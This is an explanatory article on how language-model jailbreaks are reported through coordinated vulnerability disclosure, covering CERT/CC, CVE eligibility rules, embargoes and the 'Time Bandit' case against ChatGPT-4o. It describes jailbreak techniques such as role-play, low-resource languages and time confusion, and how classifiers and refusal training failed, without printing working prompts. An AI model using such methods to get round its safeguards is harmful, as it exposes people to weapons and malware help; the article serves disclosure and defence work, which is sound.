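# Reporting Language Model Jailbreaks Through National Vulnerability Coordination Centres

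## Jailbreaks and the practice of coordinated disclosure

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its developer's safeguards. Anyone who finds one has to decide whom to tell, and when to make it public. With ordinary software, the long-standing practice is for the finder to report the problem privately to the company responsible, which gets a limited time to fix it before it becomes public. If the finder and the company cannot manage this between themselves, a third party can step in, and many countries have a national centre for this. The best known in the United States is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which the federal cybersecurity agency CISA sponsors. In 2025 CERT/CC published two notices about language model jailbreaks, but it is unclear how well a procedure built for software suits jailbreaks.

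### What a jailbreak gets past

A safeguard is any measure a developer takes to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as instructions for building a weapon or breaking into a network. One safeguard is refusal training, which comes late in a model's development. The developer trains the model on dangerous requests paired with suitable refusals, or rewards it for giving safe answers rather than unsafe ones. Another safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that checks the user's request or the model's answer and blocks it if it looks dangerous.

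In a jailbreak, a user sends ordinary text through the ordinary interface and gets help that the model refuses when the same user asks plainly. The text might wrap the request in role-play or put it in a language that safety training barely covered. The jailbreak does not alter the model or break into the developer's computers.

Some jailbreaks work only for one topic. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, which makes it more serious, since its owner does not need a new trick for each question. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that research by one of them turned up tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple techniques that anyone can look up. (Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers,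 and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. Both have an interest in easier reporting.)

The same jailbreak technique often works on models from several companies. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 openly available models and found that the more alike two models are in how they represent ordinary text internally, the more likely a strong jailbreak for one is to work on the other. But transfer is unreliable, especially to models with heavy safety training. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites older results in which prompts that researchers had tuned on two open models succeeded more than 45% of the time on Claude 1 and GPT-4, and more than 85% on GPT-3.5. Those models are long obsolete, so the rates are no guide to current ones.

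A finder who reports a jailbreak to only one company may leave several others exposed. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny of the Software Engineering Institute observes that a person who spots a problem in one system is not checking every other company whose product might share it.

### Private report, embargo, fix, publication

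GitLab makes a platform on which programmers store and review code. A researcher known as joaxcar found that outside text could act as instructions to a language model inside the product, an attack called prompt injection. Apart from involving AI, the case was ordinary. The researcher reported the flaw through GitLab's bug bounty, a programme that pays for accepted reports. In such cases the details stay private for an agreed period, called an embargo, while the company works on a repair. GitLab fixed the flaw in versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. The public record, which is in the database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists the affected versions and credits joaxcar. It also links to the technical details, though readers need permission to open them. Anyone who runs GitLab can check their version against the record and update.

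CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* describes coordinated vulnerability disclosure as a process of gathering information from finders, coordinating how the people concerned share it, and disclosing both the vulnerability and ways to mitigate it.

Coordinated disclosure grew out of a long dispute between researchers and vendors, the companies that make the products. Immediate publication warns users and forces the vendor to act, but it also gives attackers a method that nobody can stop for a while. Secrecy keeps the method from attackers unless they find it themselves, but it also leaves users uninformed and lets the vendor postpone a fix indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call coordinated disclosure a "hard-won compromise". The finder delays publication, and the vendor gives up the power to prevent it. They write that embargoes traditionally lasted a few months, during which finders could tell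 other affected parties privately.

AI researchers have already borrowed the practice. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) cites the Google researchers who got ChatGPT to reproduce pieces of its training data, told OpenAI privately, and waited 90 days before they published.

Most reports need only a finder and a vendor, but some also need a coordinator, a third party that passes the report between the finder and the affected companies and manages publication. A coordinator can help when a vendor doesn't respond. CERT/CC notes that some vendors have no process for receiving reports, and says that neither finder nor coordinator has to wait indefinitely for a vendor that is making no progress. A coordinator can also help when there is a dispute over what, if anything, the vendor should do, or when a problem affects more vendors than one person can reach. When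 many vendors are involved, CERT/CC suggests a shorter embargo, because the chance that it fails "grows dramatically" as more parties join. A jailbreak that works on many companies' models therefore needs a coordinator more than most problems do, and is also harder to keep secret.

### Is a jailbreak a vulnerability?

Coordinators and public databases deal in vulnerabilities. If a jailbreak is not one, a developer has a ready reason to turn the report away.

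The closest thing to an official definition of a vulnerability comes from the CVE Program, an international effort to catalogue publicly known vulnerabilities. It gives each one a CVE ID, a standard public identifier that lets vendors, researchers and users be sure they are discussing the same problem. Organisations authorised to assign these IDs, many of them vendors, work under the program's rules. The *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, "causing a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy".

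A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to attack a company's network does not breach confidentiality, which protects information from people with no right to it, because it exposes no other user's messages and none of the developer's secrets. It does not affect availability either, since the service keeps running for everyone. There is some disagreement about integrity, which means that nobody tampers with data or systems without authority. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, counts jailbreaks as damage to integrity because they make a system's output less trustworthy and because bad output can spread into other data and applications. This seems hard to justify in the typical case, since the person who typed the jailbreak wanted the answer and nobody's data changed. The harm falls outside the product, on whoever owns the network.

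The clause on security policy is more promising. A developer that trains a model to refuse help with cyberattacks, and runs a classifier to back this up, has something very like a policy, and the jailbreak violates it. The two sides disagree about whether this is a security policy or merely a rule about content, and the CVE rules do not settle it. Under those rules, numbering authorities should not count behaviour with no security impact as a vulnerability. They also should not count the evasion of a detector unless, for example, the product "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern" and fails. A developer that advertises a classifier for questions about biological weapons comes fairly close to making such a claim. An authority may not refuse an identifier solely because the product is AI. If it cannot reach a clear decision after an honest effort, it should assign an identifier so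 that people can at least discuss the problem.

The developer usually decides first whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. OpenAI is a numbering authority for its own products, and its published policy excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations and directs people who find them to other channels (OpenAI, 2025). But under the CVE rules, if an issue is public and the responsible authority has declined to act or has not replied within 72 hours, a higher body in the programme must decide whether a vulnerability exists.

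The fullest case against assigning CVE IDs to models is NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. NVIDIA argues that a model that answers a jailbreak is still turning input into output as it was trained to, and that the weakness is in the surrounding application, which failed to detect or limit a hostile request. It compares the model to a database behind a badly written website, where the site is at fault if an attacker extracts data through it. NVIDIA also argues that a CVE ID should help users find and repair a particular product, whereas a notice that one model is vulnerable to adversarial prompts only repeats what is true of all models. It allows one possible exception, for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training to carry a hidden trigger. The CVE Program's own AI working group leans toward the same view. It held that most issues arise in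 applications of AI models and fewer in the models themselves, according to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025).

This reasoning suits a business that downloads a model and builds a product around it. It applies less well to ChatGPT or Claude, where one company trains the model, runs the classifiers and operates the service. Even if the fault lies in the application, the application is that company's product, and NVIDIA accepts that any appropriate CVE ID should be assigned to the application. The objection about usefulness is harder to answer, because users of a hosted chatbot can do very little with an identifier.

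CERT/CC staff have used a wider definition for years. *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021) defines a vulnerability solely by the violation of a security policy, and lists design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems among the possible causes. A jailbreak fits that definition fairly well. It would not have met an older CVE definition, which appears on the *Vulnerabilities* page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and limited vulnerabilities to weaknesses in "computational logic", such as code. A jailbreak is a borderline case under the current CVE definition, and a developer who says it plainly falls outside is leaving out the clause on security policy.

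### Flaws, and a panel to judge them

Cattell and colleagues, from the hosting company Hugging Face and the security research community AI Village, concluded that an earlier CVE definition, which lacked the policy clause, excludes too many real problems with AI, including bias. They propose the broader term "flaw", for "unexpected model behavior" outside the purpose and limits that the developer has set down for the model. Later work on AI reporting uses the word for any condition or behaviour that lets an AI system violate a safety, security or similar policy, which is also broader than a security vulnerability.

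Under their scheme, each developer publishes an extended model card, which states the system's intent (what it is for) and its scope (which known problems the developer cannot or will not fix within about a year). A finder submits sample inputs, the outputs the model should not have produced, and an argument that these contradict the card. The developer checks that the samples support the report and then decides whether the behaviour violates the card. It may reject the report as out of scope, as intended behaviour or as statistically unsound. The finder can appeal any rejection to an independent panel, which can examine the developer's confidential data without passing it to the finder and can recognise the flaw over the developer's objection. Cattell and colleagues planned a trial at DEF CON 32, the 2024 edition of a large hacker conference, with real model cards, a developer answering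 reports and a panel for disputes.

Judging jailbreaks against a model's card is attractive because it shifts the argument from the meaning of "vulnerability" to what the developer promised. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to help with weapons is a flaw if the developer states in the card that the chatbot refuses such help, but not if the developer describes a bare model without protections.

The drawback is that developers write their own cards, so a developer that dislikes jailbreak reports can declare jailbreaks out of scope. Cattell and colleagues partly anticipate this with a "common use" clause, which would bring widespread uses of a general-purpose model into scope even if the developer did not list them. But they also leave the implementation to vendors, so developers can choose not to have a panel.

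### Where models differ from software

Even with an agreed definition, a jailbreak report is hard to handle with the methods that worked for GitLab, because a language model's output is probabilistic. The same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. If a jailbreak works 30% of the time, a developer who tries it once has a 70% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and may close the report in good faith. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Angell and colleagues warn that a single response is not enough to judge a jailbreak, and they took ten for each prompt. They also separated the average harmfulness of the ten answers from that of the worst one. A finder's report should do the same, because a method that fails nine times in ten is still dangerous when someone is willing to repeat it.

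Hosted models also change without users installing anything. GitLab's customers had to learn about the flaw to update, which is a large part of why vendors publish at all. When a developer adjusts a hosted chatbot, every user gets the change at once, often with no visible version number. OpenAI generally does not reserve CVE IDs for problems on its own servers, although the CVE Program has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. Because repairs reach users so quickly, an embargo could in principle be much shorter than for installed software. But as Cattell and colleagues point out, nobody can reproduce the problem after the repair, so a finder who did not document it thoroughly beforehand has little to show a coordinator. When people download a model and run it themselves, the developer cannot update the copies already in use.

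A fix may block one phrasing of a jailbreak but not the next. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, warned before today's chatbots arrived that patches for machine-learning systems often close a hole only partly, and are expensive or reduce performance. It advised stressing mitigation over patching in disclosures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more hopeful, and say that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If developers can do this, the embargo can end with the fix, as it does for software. But if they can block only particular wordings, publishing the general technique gives attackers a starting point for variations that still work. A later version of the model may also bring back a problem that was fixed. Cattell and colleagues propose keeping the samples from every accepted report and rerunning them at intervals.

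## How CERT/CC handles a report about an AI system

CERT/CC is part of the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre in Pittsburgh. The institute created the first computer emergency response team in 1988, and many countries later set up their own. CERT/CC's sponsor, CISA, is part of the US Department of Homeland Security.

CERT/CC receives public money but is not a regulator. Its staff can contact a company, pass information between the company and the finder, try to settle disagreements and publish a notice. They cannot fine anyone, demand internal documents or order a fix. The only real pressure they can apply is publication, which works best on companies that dislike appearing in a public notice. If a developer has ignored a finder, CERT/CC offers the finder an intermediary the developer is more likely to answer and a date by which the problem will probably become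 public.

### From the form to the vulnerability note

The finder first fills in an online form of 23 to 29 fields, 13 of them required. The report can concern any vendor's system, and the finder can stay anonymous. The report goes into VINCE, CERT/CC's case management platform.

CERT/CC staff try to verify the report and decide whether to take it on. They may turn away a valid report because the problem is minor or they are short of time. They also consider whether CERT/CC's involvement would add anything, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. A jailbreak is therefore a stronger candidate if it affects several developers, or a developer that does not answer, than if it affects one developer with a working report channel.

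Reports about hosted models are harder to verify than reports about most software. An analyst can install an ordinary program and watch what it does internally, but mostly has to test a hosted chatbot by typing in prompts and reading the answers, as the finder did. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* describes AI systems as often opaque even to their developers.

If CERT/CC accepts the case, it contacts the vendor and forwards the report, along with the finder's name and contact details unless the finder objects. If the vendor replies, CERT/CC helps it develop and test a fix where necessary and notifies downstream vendors, whose products depend on the affected one. For a language model, these would include companies that build their own chatbots on it. If the vendor does not reply, CERT/CC tries to warn the downstream vendors, sends the vendor a reminder,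 and then publishes.

Before publication, CERT/CC may share a report with anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution. Its examples are outside experts, operators of critical infrastructure, vendors whose products turn out not to be vulnerable, and its own sponsors. CISA is one of those sponsors, so it could learn of a reported jailbreak.

CERT/CC normally sends a draft of the vulnerability note to the vendor and the finder for comments one or two weeks before the planned publication date. The finished note describes the problem, explains how to fix or mitigate it, and credits the finder unless the finder prefers otherwise. CERT/CC can still decide at this stage not to publish.

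A finder who submits a report accepts that CERT/CC has the final say over coordination and what appears on its website. But CERT/CC tells finders that the information remains theirs and that they may publish it whenever they like, so the embargo depends on the finder's willingness to wait as much as on the vendor's cooperation.

### The 45-day period

By default, CERT/CC publishes 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix exists. In its guidance for finders and vendors, however, the 45 days start when it first tries to contact the vendor. The two dates should usually be close, since staff forward reports as soon as they practically can, but they could be further apart if a jailbreak takes a long time to reproduce.

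CERT/CC can move the publication date in either direction. It is likely to publish sooner if attackers are already exploiting the problem or if the threat is especially serious. It allows more time when the fix requires changing something many products rely on, such as a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. Vendors can negotiate the date, and CERT/CC promises to make a good-faith effort to tell them its plans before it publishes.

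CERT/CC announced its 45-day deadline in October 2000, in nearly the same words as today's policy (CERT/CC, 2000). Many others now allow longer. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days. CERT/CC argues that a shorter deadline would not help because 45 days is already difficult for a large organisation. It also argues that withholding a problem until a fix exists would not help, because finders who see no responsible route to publication often feel they have to publish on their own to force the vendor to act.

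It is unclear how the exceptions apply to jailbreaks. If people are already trading a method online, CERT/CC may have reason to publish early. If the method exploits something common to the way most companies train their models, it looks more like a faulty standard, and CERT/CC may have reason to wait. Both reasons can apply to the same jailbreak. The policy leaves the decision to CERT/CC's judgement of the community's best interests, which is probably sensible, but a finder cannot predict the publication date with much confidence.

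### "Affected", "Not Affected" and "Unknown"

A vulnerability note lists the vendors that CERT/CC contacted and marks each one "Affected", "Not Affected" or "Unknown", according to whether its product has the problem. "Unknown" means that the question is open, usually because the vendor has not answered. A product marked "Unknown" may be just as vulnerable as one marked "Affected", though readers can easily mistake the status for a mild form of "Not Affected".

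CVE records use similar terms. Under the CVE Program's rules, every record must list at least one product as affected or unknown. The organisation responsible for the record should resolve an unknown status within a reasonable time, but can leave it permanently if, for instance, people suspect that a product is affected but nobody has investigated.

The status usually reflects what the vendor reported about its own product. This causes fairly little trouble with software, because a given version either contains the faulty code or doesn't. But a jailbreak may work on one attempt in twenty, or may have stopped working the week before the vendor replied. A vendor may also not consider jailbreaks vulnerabilities and answer "Not Affected" for that reason, even though the method works on its model.

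Vendors can add a statement to explain their answer. CERT/CC publishes authenticated vendor statements even when they contradict its own assessment, so a note can contain two incompatible accounts of the same problem. For a jailbreak, the statement is often more informative than the status. The status also depends on whether the vendor responds. A vendor that ignores CERT/CC is listed as "Unknown", which looks less alarming than the "Affected" given to a vendor that investigates and admits a problem.

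### Vultron, a formal model of disclosure

When a report concerns many vendors, they rarely move at the same speed. One may have finished its fix while another is still deciding whether the report is valid. CERT/CC has developed Vultron, a formal model of such cases, and acknowledges that a Homeland Security contract partly funded it.

Vultron tracks how each participant is handling a report separately from the embargo. A participant may have received the report, judged it valid, accepted it for work, put it off or closed it. Each participant has its own status, so one developer can be working on a jailbreak that another has rejected. The embargo applies to the whole case. Someone proposes it, the participants agree to it and perhaps revise it, and eventually it ends.

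The third part is the state of the vulnerability itself, which depends on six events:

- the vendor learns of the vulnerability;
- a fix is ready;
- users have the fix;
- the public learns of the vulnerability;
- a working exploit becomes public;
- someone observes attacks.

The vendor's three events have to happen in order, so none, one, two or all three have occurred, which makes four possibilities. Each of the other three events may or may not have happened, which makes 2³ = 8 combinations. A case can therefore be in any of 4 × 8 = 32 states.

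The same approach gives the number of ways a case can unfold. Six events have 6! = 720 possible orders, and 120 of these keep the vendor's three events in sequence. The model also assumes that if an exploit appears before the public knows of the vulnerability, the public learns of it next, and that if the public knows before the vendor does, the vendor finds out next. These assumptions leave 70 possible histories. In the best ones, users are protected before the public or any attacker learns of the problem, and coordinators spend much of their effort trying to steer cases toward these histories.

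Jailbreaks fit this model imperfectly. For a hosted chatbot, a fix reaches users almost as soon as it is ready. But a clear public description of a jailbreak may be enough for a reader to use it, so the vulnerability and a working exploit can become public at the same time. Careless publication is therefore more harmful than it is for software that takes weeks of skilled work to attack. The larger difficulty is that the model treats a fix as something that either has or hasn't happened, and a partial fix falls between the two.

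### The AI Security Incident Response Team

In 2023 the Software Engineering Institute set up a separate AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT). It began partial operation in August and full operation in October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024). In its founding announcement, Carnegie Mellon University said the team would analyse and respond to threats and security incidents that arise from advances in AI, and lead research into handling them. People report to AISIRT through CERT/CC's ordinary form.

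AISIRT concentrates on AI systems that defence and national security organisations use or are interested in. This remit is narrower than CERT/CC's and does not obviously cover a jailbreak of a consumer chatbot, although defence agencies increasingly use the same models as everyone else. Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill, the head of the institute's CERT division, presented the team's work at the RSA security conference in 2024. McIlvenny defined its subject broadly to include traditional software vulnerabilities, weaknesses particular to machine learning, and flaws that allow combined attacks on AI and computer systems.

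The team's lead has to be able to explain technical findings to the people affected. The team also includes system and database administrators, network engineers, machine-learning practitioners and researchers who study attackers, and it calls in specialists from the university, industry and other institutions when needed. Besides responding to incidents, the team works on tools for finding AI vulnerabilities, a framework for managing them and a service that tracks developments in the field.

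In Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*, Touhill said the early reports involved attacks on the supply of data and on algorithms, as well as defects in hardware and software. Some people were also scanning AI systems to work out details of the models behind them. All the reports were under embargo at the time, so outsiders could not judge how serious they were or how many concerned the behaviour of a model.

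AISIRT now takes part in CERT/CC's ordinary coordination work. According to Carnegie Mellon University, AISIRT's experts review AI flaws with CERT/CC, including reports that reach VINCE from FLARE-AI, a newer reporting platform. If a report warrants it, they arrange disclosure with the model's developers and with companies that build on the model.

### What the staff found difficult

McIlvenny and Touhill's main lesson from the first months was that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities". They found problems in the software and hardware surrounding AI models as well as in the models themselves, and concluded that established security procedures could be extended to cover them. In one of their examples, the low-level code that runs models on graphics processors can leak memory and expose sensitive information. A coordinator can handle a leak like that much like any other, by identifying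 the faulty code, finding out which products contain it and getting the vendors to repair it.

They also learned that the complexity of AI systems made it harder to sort reports by urgency and to diagnose the cause of a problem, and that good tools for finding vulnerabilities did not yet exist. McIlvenny estimated that at least 20% of the team's structure would have to change. The two recommended security training designed for AI developers, and that specialists attack AI systems throughout development to find weaknesses early.

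CERT/CC's list of common challenges began with a study of internet-connected devices in 2014 and 2015, and staff later noticed that many of the same problems occurred with AI. For example, a company may use another company's model in its product but be unable to inspect the model easily. If someone reports a jailbreak, the company may not be able to tell whether the weakness is in the model or in its own additions.

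Vendors that are new to vulnerability disclosure are another problem. CERT/CC finds that many have no process for handling outside reports and are surprised that anyone intends to publish. Its staff compare conversations with these vendors to the stages of grief, from denial through anger and bargaining to acceptance. Some of the vendors are small or young, and others have strong engineers who have never had to think about hostile users on the internet. The biggest AI developers have had time to adjust, but companies that build products on their models may not have.

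The most important difference is that people in AI do not agree on what they are negotiating about. Most software vendors and researchers now take the embargo for granted. When CERT/CC talked with the AI community, it was not always clear what people expected of a disclosure policy or what "fixing" a vulnerability would mean. If a developer reduces a jailbreak's success rate from 80% to 5%, its security team and the finder may disagree about whether the case is closed. Vendors and finders could settle part of this by agreeing at the start of a case on a set of test prompts and the success rate that would count as fixed.

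### When an AI flaw gets a CVE ID

CERT/CC wants every eligible vulnerability it coordinates to have a CVE ID. If an affected vendor is itself a numbering authority, CERT/CC prefers that the vendor assign the ID. CERT/CC assigns it when none of the affected vendors is a numbering authority, when a vendor that is one declines or is unable to, or when a case involves several vendors and working out who is responsible would take too long. CERT/CC could therefore still assign an ID to a jailbreak of an OpenAI model, even though OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its own assignments.

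But the jailbreak still has to be eligible for a CVE ID. The CVE Program made that a little harder on 25 August 2026, when its new rules dropped the exception for products that claim to detect a specific pattern. The program now advises against counting the bypass of "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation techniques as a vulnerability. Its examples of exceptions are a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective" and a specific vulnerability in a technique's implementation.

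Classifiers are imperfect, so a developer can cite this rule against most jailbreak reports. A universal jailbreak, which works on nearly every topic, is a better candidate for the first exception. A finder could also argue that the rule on detectors doesn't cover refusal training, because refusal training is part of how the model behaves. The program kept the definition's clause on violating a security policy, so the argument remains open, but on balance the new wording favours developers.

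How a disagreement over an identifier is handled depends on whether the problem is public. During an embargo, if the vendor's numbering authority decides that no vulnerability exists, anyone who wants an identifier must use the program's dispute procedure. If the authority accepts the vulnerability but chooses not to assign an identifier, CERT/CC may assign one without a dispute. Once the problem is public, a refusal goes straight to the program's higher body, which has 72 hours to get an identifier assigned if it decides that a vulnerability exists. This gives a finder who has been refused an awkward incentive to publish first.

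A new provision may help finders who do not want to sign a confidentiality agreement. It requires numbering authorities to offer a way to request a CVE ID without terms that restrict assigning and publishing it. An authority that fails to do so loses its right to decide first whether to assign an ID. A developer that accepts reports only through a bounty programme with strict secrecy terms could break this rule.

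A jailbreak that works on several companies' models is hard to count under the CVE rules. Products should normally get separate CVE IDs unless they share the same vulnerable code, in which case they share one. Rival developers train their own models, so a jailbreak that works on ten of them would seem to need ten IDs, even though it is a single technique. Spring and colleagues explored a related difficulty in a thought experiment about giving CVE IDs to machine-learning flaws. They considered IDs both for learning algorithms and for the individual models trained with them. An ID for an algorithm would cover a weakness that many models inherit, but it would give the owner of any one model less guidance on what to do.

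The CVE Program has long been trying to write more specific guidance on AI. By August 2024 it had published the first post in a planned blog series on which AI problems belong in the catalogue, and the minutes of the CVE Board (2024) record a working group trying to define the limits. In January 2025 the working group was still drafting a position. By October it had a draft playbook for companies that release products containing AI, and the CVE Board discussed the need to distinguish vulnerabilities more precisely from weaknesses and exploits. The draft focused on issues such as prompt injection and bugs in how model files are loaded, which can let a malicious file run code on the user's computer. Both are closer to conventional software flaws than jailbreaks are.

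*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) examined entries from 2021 to 2025 with a system of AI agents in which one proposes a classification and another criticises it. The system sorts entries into those unrelated to AI, those in the AI supply chain, and "Adversarial AI", which would include jailbreaks. A rise in the total number of "AI vulnerabilities" in the CVE list could come entirely from bugs in the software that surrounds models, so it would not show that the list had begun to accept jailbreaks.

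### Money and workload in 2026

CISA funds both CERT/CC and the CVE Program, so a problem with its budget could affect both the coordinator and the identifiers it uses. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs the CVE Program under a contract that CISA extended in April 2025, hours before it was due to expire. The program was still operating in the second half of 2026, with MITRE as its secretariat.

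CERT/CC's workload has grown quickly. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco counted 18,247 new CVE records in roughly the first three and a half months of 2026, or 174 a day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). That was about 28% more than in the same period of 2025, and Gamblin forecast about 70,000 for the year. AI models that find software vulnerabilities are likely to push the number higher. CERT/CC can decline a report for lack of time, so a large volume of ordinary bugs may make it less likely to take on a jailbreak.

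Participants at a July 2026 forum on AI-driven discovery supported further work on data standards and procedures but reached no clear consensus on how far the program should change, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026). One response is a six-month trial, described in the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, that lets leading AI companies assign CVE IDs to vulnerabilities they discover in other organisations' products. The companies must have a person validate each finding, provide reproducible evidence, and leave the assignment to the supplier if it is a numbering authority. If the supplier is not one, they can assign an ID after 72 hours, provided nobody else has. The trial does not change how AI companies handle jailbreaks of their own models.

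## Time Bandit: one researcher, one developer

The first of the two jailbreak notices from 2025 is CERT/CC's vulnerability note VU#733789, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). It concerns one product and credits one finder, David Kuszmar, a freelance AI security researcher. The jailbreak, called Time Bandit, confused the model about which historical period a conversation belonged to, so it answered questions it would normally refuse.

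### Kuszmar's attempts to report it

The main account of events before CERT/CC became involved is an interview Kuszmar gave the technology news site BleepingComputer. Digitpatrox reposted the article as *Time Bandit ChatGPT jailbreak bypasses safeguards on sensitive topics*. In November 2024, Kuszmar was doing interpretability research, which studies how AI models arrive at their outputs, when he noticed that ChatGPT-4o could not work out the current date without running code. This was relevant to his hypothesis about awareness in AI systems, so he probed further and found a jailbreak. In tests, he and BleepingComputer got ChatGPT to give sensitive information about nuclear topics, weapons and malware.

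Kuszmar tried to tell OpenAI about the flaw but could not reach anyone there. He got only a referral to Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties for other companies. He did not file a report there because he thought the flaw and the information it could draw out were too sensitive to give to a third party. He then contacted CISA, the FBI and other government agencies, but none of them helped. He told BleepingComputer that for weeks he felt as if something were physically crushing him.

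In December BleepingComputer contacted OpenAI on Kuszmar's behalf and got no response either. It then pointed him to VINCE, and CERT/CC reached the company.

heise online's *ChatGPT* retells these events more harshly. In its version, OpenAI apparently ignored the problem for a long time and the authorities showed no interest. The interview doesn't quite support that. If Kuszmar never got through to anyone at OpenAI, the people who could have judged the jailbreak may not have known about it. Nor is it clear what he sent to CISA and the FBI, or which offices received it. CISA's part is still hard to excuse, because CISA sponsors CERT/CC and only had to send him a link. Kuszmar instead learned about the national coordinator from a journalist.

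His reason for avoiding Bugcrowd is debatable, because CERT/CC is also a third party and may pass a report to others before publication. But a report to Bugcrowd might well have had no effect, since OpenAI had excluded jailbreaks from its bug bounty, according to SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics*.

OpenAI also generally avoids bug bounty programmes when it reports vulnerabilities in other organisations' software, according to its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which came out about eight months after the note. It prefers to email the vendor's security team or use a private reporting feature on the code-hosting site GitHub. It reserves the right to go to coordinators, to CISA or to the public without the vendor's consent, for example when the vendor does not respond. The comparison is imperfect because the policy is about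 software and not jailbreaks, but Kuszmar similarly wanted a person to write to and somewhere else to go if nobody answered.

### From 16 December to 30 January

CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published the note 45 days later, on 30 January 2025. CERT/CC's default period is also 45 days, so the count evidently began when it contacted OpenAI, and CERT/CC neither shortened nor extended the period.

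Kuszmar found the jailbreak in November, so between 16 and 45 days passed before CERT/CC notified OpenAI. BleepingComputer made its own attempt in December before referring him to VINCE, so CERT/CC took at most about two weeks to receive the report, decide to act on it and contact the company. That is quick for an organisation that can turn down valid reports for lack of time. Kuszmar's search for someone to tell may have taken nearly as long as the embargo.

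The embargo seems to have held. BleepingComputer had known about the jailbreak since December, and its article came out together with the note.

OpenAI did not completely fix the jailbreak within the 45 days, which included Christmas and New Year. BleepingComputer learned that OpenAI was still improving its defences against this and other jailbreaks but could not commit to a date for fully fixing them. CERT/CC can allow a vendor more time, but without a target date it is hard to say how much extra time would have helped.

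### A prompt that ChatGPT removed and then answered

CERT/CC's staff reproduced the jailbreak. Several times in a row, ChatGPT removed their prompt with a statement that it violated the usage policies, then answered it anyway.

The note covers two versions of the jailbreak. In one, the user types prompts directly, which CERT/CC could do without logging in. The other uses ChatGPT's web search feature and requires an account. The version without a login is harder for OpenAI to deal with because there is no account to suspend.

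Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, describe a model's safety as a sequence of separate checkpoints. They complain that jailbreak research shows that attacks succeed, but not where or why the defences fail. CERT/CC's test gives at least a partial answer for Time Bandit. Something in the service recognised the prompt as forbidden, since ChatGPT removed it, but the model did not refuse and no later check held back the answer.

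A classifier may have checked the prompt while the model was already writing its reply, with the result controlling only whether the prompt stayed on the screen. Or the classifier may have withheld the last prompt from the model, but the model could still infer the request from the rest of the conversation. CERT/CC could observe the service only from the outside, and it published no explanation from OpenAI, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

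The fix depends on which explanation is right. If the classifier's result wasn't connected to the model's output, OpenAI could connect it without retraining anything. That would frustrate ordinary users more, because every false alarm would block an innocent question instead of just deleting it from view. If the model was piecing the request together from earlier messages, OpenAI would need a safeguard that checks whole conversations, which is harder to build.

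CERT/CC did not say how many attempts it made in its test, what share succeeded or when it ran them, so a developer could not use the results as a baseline for measuring progress. BleepingComputer obtained what it called detailed instructions for malware, but neither it nor CERT/CC reported checking whether such instructions would work, so the seriousness of the answers is uncertain. CERT/CC warned that a determined attacker could use the jailbreak to produce phishing emails and malware in bulk, but gave no example of anyone having done so.

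### "Mitigated" and "Unknown"

CERT/CC wrote under the heading "Solution" that "OpenAI has mitigated this vulnerability." It did not describe what OpenAI had changed or say whether its staff had repeated their test afterwards. It then quoted an OpenAI spokesperson, who thanked the finder and said the company was "constantly working to make our models safer and more robust". BleepingComputer received an almost identical statement. OpenAI did not mention Time Bandit or claim to have fixed anything in either version. The claim of mitigation is therefore CERT/CC's own, presumably based on something OpenAI told it.

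Further down the same page, OpenAI's status is "Unknown", and CERT/CC reports that it has "not received a statement from the vendor". The apparent contradiction probably has a procedural cause. Both fields record the vendor's formal answer, and OpenAI seems to have supplied a press statement without giving one. "Unknown" is still a strange status for a product on which CERT/CC had watched the jailbreak work, and someone who read only the vendor list would miss what the first paragraph reports.

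The problem is worse in the version of the note that CERT/CC publishes for automated tools, where it supports only two statuses, "known affected" and "known not affected". OpenAI's "Unknown" is therefore left out, and the list of products is empty. A company that uses software to check such notices against the products it relies on would find no match for ChatGPT.

BleepingComputer retested the jailbreak at the very end of the embargo and found that it still worked, with "only some mitigations in place". Its article dates the test to the day before publication, while SC Media dates it to the morning of publication.

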